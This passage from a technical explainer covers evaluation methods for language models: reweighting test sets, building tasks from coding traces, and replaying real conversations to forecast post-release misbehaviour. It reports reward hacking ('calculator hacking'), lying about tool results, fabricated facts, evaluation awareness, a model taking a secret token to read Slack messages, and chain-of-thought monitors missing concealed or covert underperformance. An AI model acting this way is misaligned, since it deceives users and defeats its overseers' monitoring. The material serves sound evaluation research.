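and the model's score becomes the weighted average over all items. Suppose a test has 800 mathematics items and 200 writing items, while live traffic is 10% mathematics and 90% writing. Each mathematics item gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each writing item gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. These weights turn the test scores of models A and B, from the earlier example, into their live values, so the developer would now release the better model.

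The correction makes the score less precise, because 200 items now determine 90% of it. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

In the example, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 800 × 0.125² + 200 × 4.5² = 4,062.5, so the 1,000 items have an effective size of about 246. The 95% margin of error on Model A's score is about 6 points either way, compared with 3 points for 1,000 items in the right proportions. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) applies the same formula to comparisons of language models and treats an effective size below half the actual size as a warning sign. Adding a million mathematics items would raise the effective size only to 247, while adding 200 writing items would raise it to 491.

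### Uses that the test set lacks

Reweighting cannot make up for a use that is missing from the test set, because q is zero for that use and there are no items to weight. Suppose legal questions make up 5% of live use, the test has none, and the model scores 0.80 on everything else after reweighting. Its live score could be anywhere from 0.76, if it fails every legal question, to 0.81, if it answers them all perfectly. A larger test that also lacked legal questions would not narrow this range.

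*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) makes this a formal condition for deployment-weighted scores. The target mix can include only kinds of item that the test covers. The paper also assumes that scores within each kind are distributed the same way in the test as in deployment, which can easily be false. If the writing items are essay questions but most users want edits to their own text, a weight of 4.5 gives more influence to questions that differ from what most users ask.

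A test can also have gaps in difficulty. Sun and colleagues consider a model that improves only on questions within a certain band of difficulty. If the band is no wider than the largest gap between neighbouring test questions, the test may have no questions in that band, and repeating it won't reveal the improvement. Their tool BenchFill rewrites existing questions to fill such gaps. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21–39%.

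In 2024, Ailem and colleagues found that weighting prompts at random could change a model's score by up to 10% on three of their four benchmarks and by up to 3% on news summarisation. But random weights are a poor model of real changes in use. They vary independently from item to item, so they move a score about as much as redrawing the questions from the same source would. For a model that gets 60% of 1,200 items right, redrawing the questions gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Real changes in use affect whole subjects at once. For example, model A loses 21 points when mathematics falls from 80% of requests to 10%.

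### Recombining existing benchmarks

When a test lacks items for some use, another benchmark may already contain them. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, which combines 54 benchmarks, totalling 839,000 items in 10 languages. A small language model labels each item with its subject, the skill it tests and whether it concerns a particular culture. An evaluator can then specify a mix of these labels and draw a test set to match. On a validation set, the subject labels were 87% accurate and the other two kinds at least 96%.

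A benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. About 65% of the English items fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects, though some of these will be labelling errors. The researchers also drew 1,000-item tests in four ways, including one that followed Chatbot Arena's mix of subjects, and ran 15 open-weight models on them. The average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 points between the four mixes in English and by 5.0 points in Korean. When they specified a mix for a legal chatbot, the top two models swapped places. This could affect which model a law firm chooses, but a few questions may be enough to swap neighbouring models.

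Unlike BenchHub, which uses fixed labels, *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) accepts a description in ordinary language, such as "creating Matplotlib visualizations". A language model writes three example questions for the described use, the software finds the most similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites, and a language model removes those that are clearly off topic. A search takes about five seconds.

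The results show which uses existing tests cover poorly. In a search for items about writing functions, a language-model judge considered 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant when the language was Python, but 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A developer whose users mostly write Go would have few relevant test items to reweight.

Test items on relevant subjects can still measure the wrong thing. For questions about Hinduism, models that ranked near the top on a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom on passage-completion items. Both tools help find gaps and assemble a better mix of subjects, but the items keep their original format and lack the files, history and tools that come with a real request.

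### Turning coding sessions into tasks

To keep that context, developers can build tasks from records of real use. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. It started with 20,000 anonymised traces from June and July 2026, sampled in roughly equal numbers per day from users who had consented to research. A trace records the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified 14,603 traces as code-related and labelled each one by task type and technical domain, both at a broad and a detailed level, and by usage scenario and the user's role.

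The researchers then selected 300 candidates to match these 14,603. Each label has a target, t, equal to its share of the coding traces multiplied by 300. An algorithm adds one trace at a time, choosing the one that does most to fill labels still below their targets. Each label adds (t − c)/t to a trace's priority, where c is the number of traces already in the set with that label, or nothing once the target is met. For example, if the target for bug fixes is 40 and the set has 30, a bug fix gets 0.25 from that label. The algorithm matches each kind of label separately, so the set could have the right numbers of bug fixes and web projects but too few bug fixes in web projects.

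A model then screened the candidates for tasks that were clear, feasible and hard enough to distinguish one agent from another, with five votes on each. After people decided the borderline cases, 129 tasks remained.

An agent can't attempt these tasks without the user's files, and traces contain only the parts the original agent saw. Shi and colleagues restore those parts exactly, download public data sets where they can identify them, and have Claude Opus 4.6 invent plausible contents for the rest. They also remove anything the original agent created, since it might reveal the solution. Reviewers accepted 38 of 46 restored workspaces in a calibration study.

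The system rebuilds the software environment from clues in the trace. If the agent used a package without installing it, the package must have been there at the start. The system then reruns the recorded tool calls in order, and a model scores how closely each new result matches the recorded one, from 0 to 1. The average over all calls is called the replay score, although the procedure doesn't involve a new model's responses. Poor matches reveal missing files or packages, which the system adds before trying again, usually up to three times.

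The mean replay score across 132 calibration cases, which are separate from the 129 final tasks, rose from 0.8192 before the repairs to 0.9175 after them. The score shows that the rebuilt environment supports what the original agent did. But a new agent might open a file that the original never read and find invented contents, and replaying the old calls would not detect this. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks still lack core files after human checks.

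### Scoring finished work by rubric

The original request rarely comes with software tests, and there may be many good ways to fulfil it. Shi and colleagues therefore grade the finished work on 11 qualities, each from 0 to 2. Accuracy counts for 50% of the total, code quality for 35% and user experience for 15%. One of the 11 qualities, whether the code runs, counts for 20% of the total, so work that gets a 1 on it and a 2 on everything else scores 90 out of 100. A language model examines the code, runs the program and grades the work three times.

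The judge is better at separating usable from unusable work than at assigning exact grades. On 56 pieces of work, it agreed with the human reference grades 93.0% of the time about whether a given quality was at least partly adequate, which is about as often as individual annotators did. For the exact grade, its average agreement beyond chance (κ) was 0.17, compared with 0.54 for the annotators, and its agreement on readability was slightly below chance.

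This matters if developers optimise on the rubric. When models revised their work using feedback based on the rubric, their scores rose by 10 points on average, more than when they simply tried again. The same rubric was used to guide and grade the revisions, so part of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences. Some of the gain was real, though. For example, one model added a missing interface that worked in a browser.

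The software around the model also affected the scores. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about 77 in Claude Code and 86 in OpenHands, another agent program.

### SWE-bench beside real coding requests

Shi and colleagues also labelled 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, and compared them with the 14,603 coding traces. The table gives the total variation distance from those traces, where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap.

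| Label | SWE-bench | 300 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Broad task type | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Detailed task type | 0.788 | 0.019 |
| Usage scenario | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Broad technical domain | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Detailed technical domain | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User role | 0.249 | 0.006 |

Missing labels inflate the distances for task type. About 48% of the coding traces had no task-type label, and the calculation counts "unlabelled" as a category that SWE-bench lacks. Among labelled requests, programming makes up 53.1% of traffic and all of SWE-bench, so the distance falls from 0.72 to 0.47. That is still a large mismatch. Bug fixing alone accounts for 67.4% of SWE-bench and 13.8% of labelled coding requests.

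The candidates are closer to the traffic than a random sample of the same size would usually be. With 20 equally common categories, for instance, the expected distance for a random sample of 300 is about 0.10.

Coding traffic also differs between products. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 agent sessions in JetBrains programming software in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of requests, nearly twice the share in the Trace2Eval traffic, although the two studies define their categories differently. Three public collections of coding sessions differed from the JetBrains sessions and from one another. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no coding benchmark can be realistic for everyone, so benchmark makers should name their target use and measure it.

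They also propose a cheaper method than rebuilding users' files. It keeps the projects and tests of SWE-Bench Pro but divides each task into three messages and adds questions about the code, as real users do. This brought the benchmark closer to JetBrains sessions in length and in the types and order of requests. Dividing the tasks roughly doubled the agents' costs without consistently changing how many they solved. But the underlying tasks are still mostly bug fixes and new features, because nobody has a reliable automatic way to grade requests such as planning or code review.

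### What screening removes

The close match in the table is for the 300 Trace2Eval candidates before screening, which removed 171 of them. Removing 57% of a set can change the share of some kinds of request by up to 57 percentage points. Shi and colleagues tried to preserve the mix of labels while screening, but the screening selects on difficulty and dependence on private systems, which the labels don't record.

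The screening excludes trivial edits, simple lookups and setup work because they don't distinguish between agents. Suppose these make up 40% of live requests, and an agent succeeds at 95% of them and 60% of the others. Its live success rate is 74%, but it would score 60% on the screened test. The screening also excludes tasks that need private files, login-protected services or a company's internal systems. If agents do worse on these, leaving them out raises the score. The two errors could cancel or one could dominate, and we can't tell which from the labels. The test may still rank agents well on substantial, self-contained projects, but that is narrower than measuring their value in live use.

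For *RealClawBench*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built 281 tasks from 76,155 sessions in which people used OpenClaw, an agent that works with files and commands. The mix of broad task types and the numbers of turns and tool calls changed little at every stage of filtering. But when they compared the finished set with other benchmarks using a common set of categories, its distance from the original sessions was 0.271, compared with 0.804 for SWE-bench.

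Lv and colleagues created some of that distance deliberately by giving rare categories a minimum number of tasks. They offer a second score that corrects for this by weighting each category's pass rate by its share of real sessions. But they also removed any request that a program couldn't check, so the weighting can't bring back requests that need subjective judgement. Trace2Eval's rubric can cover such requests, but its judge is less reliable than a program.

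### Random, stratified and difficulty-targeted samples

The simplest way to choose items from traffic is uniform random sampling, which gives every request the same chance of being chosen. The model's average score on the sample is then an unbiased estimate of its score on that traffic. However, *HoloCosm* (2026) notes that evaluators usually draw one subset and reuse it for every model, so an unlucky draw affects all their comparisons.

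More elaborate methods of choosing items often do no better than random sampling, at least for shrinking an existing benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tested four methods that pick varied items without using models' past results. They often estimated the full score less accurately than a random fifth of the items did. When Ailem and colleagues added the most dissimilar prompts first, every model scored about 50% on the first 400 items of one benchmark, while scores on random subsets stayed close to the full score. Methods that use past results can help with very small tests. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found an advantage mainly at 100 items or fewer, and by 500 items one such method was no better than random sampling at telling apart models whose scores differed by two points.

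Conversations that reach human reviewers are rarely a random sample of traffic. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that reviewers often see a conversation because someone complained or a filter flagged it. A test set built from reviewed conversations would therefore overrepresent requests that went badly, much as voluntary ratings can overrepresent dissatisfied users.

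Stratified sampling draws a chosen number of items from each category. If the numbers follow the live shares, differences between categories no longer add to the sampling error. With n items, the variance of the average score falls from σ²/n to

(σ² − Σ p_k(μ_k − μ)²) / n,

where σ² is the variance of individual scores, μ_k is the average in category k and μ is the overall average. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) proves that this is never worse than a simple random sample of the same size. The gain may be small, however. For model A in live traffic, the variance falls by only 3.5%. For a model that succeeds at 95% of one half of its requests and 20% of the other, it falls by 58%.

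Stratifying is more useful for rare categories, such as relationship advice, which makes up about 2% of traffic. A proportional sample of 1,000 requests would include only 20 of these, so a 70% success rate on them would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If the developer includes 200 among the 1,000 instead, the margin falls to about 6 points. Importance weights then make the overall score reflect the live mix of requests, and that score is about as precise as one from a random sample of 832. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly proposes publishing a deployment-weighted score beside the plain average, along with a separate test of rare requests where failures are likely.

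*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) samples evenly across categories to measure each about equally well, and cautions that the unweighted result doesn't describe the natural mix of categories. If the overall score matters most, *ReLE* (2026) suggests testing 5% of each category first, then adding more items in the categories where results vary most.

Difficulty-targeted sampling keeps the items that are hard for models. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored too high to be told apart, so it kept only the hardest groups. It also removed 24 tasks on which a model should refuse or ask for clarification. *OmniStepBench* (2026) describes its evaluation as "deployment-aware", yet it removes any single-step task that a mid-sized model solved in all three attempts. Such tests are good at ranking strong models on hard work, but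 their scores don't estimate how often models succeed in ordinary use.

Weights can't correct this if easy items have no chance of being selected. A developer could instead keep every hard item and a random tenth of the easy ones, then count each selected easy item ten times. The test would still concentrate on hard items, and the weighted score would reflect all the traffic the items came from. The same approach would work for choosing the most informative turn of a long conversation.

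### When to renew a test set

How often to renew a test set depends on how quickly the mix of requests changes and how much a model's performance varies between kinds of request. The average score can shift by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes, multiplied by the difference between the model's best and worst categories. In the Copilot study, that distance was about 0.168 for the mix of intents over six months. If a model's success rate varies by up to 20 points between intents, a score based on the old mix could be off by up to 3.4 points. A developer who can accept an error of 2 points would have to update the mix every three to four months if it kept changing at that rate.

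The OpenClaw tasks went out of date more slowly. Their distance from a later set of 11,638 sessions was 0.263, about the same as their distance from the sessions they came from.

Updating the weights requires only new category shares, so a developer could do it monthly. New tasks are necessary when people start using the product for something the set doesn't cover, when models have seen the existing tasks in training, or when nearly every model solves them. A new model or feature can change what people ask, so its release is also a good time to check. Lv and colleagues publish each new set as a separate version, with a record of the period it covers and how much the mix has changed. Running an older model on the new version as well would show whether a change in scores comes from the models or from the test.

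## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

To build a test set from real traffic, a developer has to turn requests into tasks and leave out those that are hard to grade. Replay avoids much of this selection by giving a new model stored conversation prefixes and collecting its next response, so the requests keep their real frequencies and most of their context. Williams and colleagues call OpenAI's version Deployment Simulation. They used it to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, and OpenAI notes the method could also estimate other properties.

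### From stored prefix to forecast

Suppose GPT-5.4 is about to replace GPT-5.2. The method has six steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and keeps the prefix that ends with each one.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply, in an environment meant to work like the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI doesn't yet track.
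4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list and fix a grader for each one. A grader is a set of instructions that a language model follows to decide whether a reply shows the behaviour.
5. The share of replies that a grader flags becomes the forecast of that behaviour's prevalence.
6. After release, the same graders label live GPT-5.4 conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

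Fixing the graders in advance stops the researchers from adjusting them to fit the results. But an accurate forecast only shows that the graders flag replayed and live replies equally often. If a grader misses half of all deceptive replies, the predicted and measured rates will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate. Some graders depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so they could miss deception that the model doesn't write down.

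Each replay produces only one new reply. The earlier replies in the conversation are still GPT-5.2's, and nobody sees how the user would have responded to GPT-5.4. Replay might therefore underestimate the problem if a model gradually encouraged a delusion over twenty messages. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded business and API traffic, OpenAI employees and the coding agent Codex, so their main results apply to consumer chat.

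The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of deception. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered their final forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the live results. OpenAI therefore didn't have the final forecasts when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

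### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
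| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became more common.

The median forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that every behaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2 typically gave an error of about the same size. Across three releases, the forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This partly reflects the large differences between behaviours, some of which are more than 100 times as common as others. Any method that gets these rough levels right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing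 changed.

The researchers had registered a formal comparison of these two methods. For a forecast p and K flagged replies among N live ones, they calculated the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was no better (p = 0.66). The study therefore provides no evidence of an overall gain over using the last release's rates. It doesn't show that the two methods are equally good either, because the average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average, and without lying about tools, it would have done much worse.

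Replay was more useful for predicting the direction of large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's difficult prompts, which come from earlier models' failures. Among kinds of disallowed content whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13. The replay predictions come from comparing replays of the new and old models, so errors that affect both replays largely cancel. For example, the replayed rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were far below the live rates, but the live rate also changed little between the two models.

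Replay's advantage over the difficult prompts comes from five cases, three of which concern extremism. No model gave an extremist reply to the difficult prompts, so every comparison on extremism was a tie and counted as a wrong prediction. This is a weakness of the difficult prompts, but replay's own forecasts of about one extremist reply per 100,000 are based on only a few flagged replies. Excluding extremism, replay's predictions were right in 9 of 10 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

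Developers don't know before a release which rates will change most, so they need to know how often replay's forecasts of large changes are right. In the published rates for disallowed content, replay forecast a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 cases, and the live rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those 12. That is good enough for deciding which behaviours to investigate before release, but not for relying on the exact rates forecast.

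OpenAI has since used replay before releases, alongside the difficult prompts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the difficult prompts about harassment, while OpenAI estimated from replay that about 0.056% of the model's replies were potential violations. The failure rate on the difficult prompts is more than 300 times the replay estimate, as one would expect from a stress test. The replay estimate also doesn't account for OpenAI's other safeguards, which would block some of these replies in live use.

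### Calculator hacking

The researchers know of one significant new form of misbehaviour in these releases, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. They call this calculator hacking and class it as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what the developer intended.

When the researchers later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found calculator hacking. The stored conversations didn't have to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it in response to ordinary requests. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which would have caught the problem only if someone had thought of it first. But this is a single retrospective success with a common behaviour, and the audit might have missed a rarer or better-concealed one.

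Replay was much less successful at forecasting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, an 85% fall from GPT-5.2, but the live rate tripled to 35.2. Auditors can discover a behaviour from a few examples, but a forecast is accurate only if the test environment prompts the behaviour as often as the live product does.

### Errors from prefixes and from the environment

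Two differences between a replay and the later release can make a forecast wrong. People may send GPT-5.4 different requests from those they sent GPT-5.2, and the replay software may not behave like the live product. To separate these effects, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations. Let r(5.4) be the live rate of some behaviour, and let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. The ratio of forecast to live rate is then

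r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)].

The first factor on the right compares the same model on the same traffic, so it measures the error from the environment. The second keeps the model and environment fixed, so it measures the effect of different prefixes. If the environment halves a rate and the old prefixes double it, the two errors cancel and the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

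With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, which they have since corrected. Preparing the conversations can also cause errors. OpenAI believes that removing identifying information caused replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricating facts in its GPT-5.5 estimates, and it warns that the estimates sometimes have "significant biases".

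The smaller effect of the prefixes is encouraging, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But this result comes from releases a few months apart in the same series, so it may not hold for a model with major new abilities. Even while one model was live, the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than it changed between adjacent releases, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations, which would also reduce the effect of such changes.

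### Whether models recognise a replay

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model that behaves better during tests will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2 to produce the replies in every setting. First, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 labelled each complete conversation as real use or a test. They then searched the first model's chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends, and for any reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored.

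| Measure | Replays | Live traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the conversation a test | 5.12% | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.007% | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.076% | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included alignment tests, software repairs from SWE-bench and mathematics competition problems. The separate copy recognised them mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Some of the live conversations it labelled as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

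Replays contain the same kinds of request as live traffic, so one would hope for similar shares of each to be labelled as tests. But a detector could label 5% of each as tests and still be able to tell a replay from the live version when shown both. The measures also don't establish how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. They do show that replay removes the obvious signs of testing found in almost every traditional test.

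### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. It may be impossible to reconstruct the files, programs and network services as they were at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would be dangerous, because it might delete data or leak secrets, which are the kinds of failure the test is meant to predict.

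OpenAI therefore uses another language model to write the tools' responses, much as a user simulator writes a customer's messages. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, using GPT-5.5 as the new model. They gave the tool simulator four kinds of help:

- The original session lets it repeat the recorded response when the new model makes the same call, including temporary failures.
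- A copy of the code from that time, in an isolated environment, lets it run commands and report the real output.
- A searchable collection of past tool calls shows it what each tool's responses usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it look up information without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the original session and the simulated one, in random order, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Each kind of help improved realism on its own.

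A result near 50% depends partly on the judge, since a more capable one might notice differences that this one missed. The researchers reduced this risk by repeatedly improving the instructions for both the judge and the simulator. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, and its rates of misbehaviour matched those in real internal use to roughly within the margins of error. This is better evidence for the forecasts than the judge's choices, because a session can look realistic without prompting the same failures as real use.

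The sessions came from OpenAI staff, and only sessions with complete records of the code were eligible. The original session also becomes less useful to the simulator when the new model approaches the task differently. Simulation may therefore be least reliable when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

### The GPT-6 Astra replays

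In a newer use of the method, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags and Sol received 73.

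The difference is too large to be chance, and what people asked can't explain it, because both models faced the same tasks. Astra had fewer flags than Sol in total but more for searching for credentials. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

The evidence on evaluation awareness is less reassuring than it was for GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The last figure isn't directly comparable because several models produced the original sessions. OpenAI gives more weight to a realism test in which Sol, as judge, mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. But Astra may have detected signs of a test that Sol missed.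 Reasoning about grading and monitoring, however, was about equally common in replays and real use.

On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better only because it recognised the tests, but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the grader relies on, so some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. Transformer's coverage of the launch quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

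### Audits with public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use the public WildChat log. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the results with each model's live rates. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. If a behaviour's live rate is 20 per 100,000, a forecast wrong by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35, and one wrong by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49.

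Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were also correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful to an auditor with no other evidence, but are wrong too often to settle a close comparison.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports the same work in more detail, with different figures. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, so both accounts report what happens when the grader can't see it either.

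| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 |
| Behaviours tracked | 20 | 19 |
| Average error on misaligned behaviours, with chain of thought | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, without chain of thought | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll say the numbers may differ because they analysed additional models. The lists of behaviours also differ slightly; for example, the blog post includes biological risks but leaves out statements that the model is being tested. In both accounts, hiding the chain of thought made results only somewhat worse on average, and in the paper the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain.

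WildChat was much less reliable for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. The blog post gives an average error of only 3.6 times for eight misaligned behaviours, including these six. The two figures must therefore come from different calculations, and the first can't mean that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 37 or more. A separate statistical comparison also found significantly larger errors for the six, probably because WildChat contains little work with tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

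Calculator hacking was the one encouraging exception among the six, because GPT-5.1 did it about as often on WildChat prefixes as in live use. The old conversations only needed to contain a suitable request, such as a calculation, for the new model to show the habit.

A public log also lets researchers test models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models for serious misalignment using invented conversations. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order.

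This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for dangerous behaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Both may measure a general tendency to behave safely. Sheahan and Carroll also consider a less favourable explanation, that common faults such as overconfidence strongly influence Petri's scores, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, gave almost the same ranking but could share that bias.

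### Failures too rare to sample

Replay can find a failure only if the sample includes a conversation that triggers it. If a failure occurs with probability p in each replay, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replays is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The table applies this to a failure that occurs once in ten million replays. The last column matters because the researchers assume, in their test for new behaviours, the audit will notice anything that appears at least ten times.

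| Replays | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | Almost 0 |
| 1.3 million | 0.13 | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | Almost 0 |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 200 million | 20 | Almost 100% | 99.5% |

A failure that occurs in one of every ten million replies would happen about 260 times a day at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume. A replay of all 1.3 million conversations in the study would probably miss it. If the graders found no cases, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about one in 430,000, more than 20 times the true rate.

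Replay tests only one reply from each conversation, so the sample has to be larger still if the failure rate is one in ten million per conversation rather than per reply. Conversations in the donated ChatGPT histories averaged six exchanges. If the failure affects only one of the six replies, a randomly chosen reply has a one-in-60-million chance of showing it. A developer would then need about 180 million replays, instead of 30 million, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

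Graders also make mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000 would produce about 300 false alarms in 30 million replays, and flag at most about three real failures. People could check 300 replies, but without those checks, the estimated failure rate would be about 100 times too high. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

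Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then weighting the results to correct for this. Suppose a filter selects 1% of traffic containing 90% of the failures. Within that 1%, the failure occurs about once in 111,000 replays, so about 330,000 replays would give a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer would have to filter about 33 million conversations to collect that many risky ones, but filtering can take much less compute than replaying. To estimate the rate across all traffic, the developer multiplies the rate in the risky group by 0.01. This estimate leaves out the 10% of failures outside the group, and it is far too low if the filter doesn't select for whatever triggers the failure.

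Larger samples and better filters don't help when the new model can do something the old one couldn't. If a chatbot gains the ability to make payments, its old conversations won't show how it handles an ambiguous request to pay someone. A developer has to write such situations for a stress test and then wait for live traffic to learn how common they are.

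## Using logs and live experiments to check offline scores

Replay shows what a new model would write, but not how people would react to it. The standard way to find out is an A/B test, in which the developer randomly assigns users to the current or the new model. The two groups then differ only by chance in their requests, skills and expectations, so if one does better than chance can explain, the model must be the cause. Unlike replay, an A/B test also lets users adapt their requests to the model they are given, though only while the test runs and only among people who already use the product.

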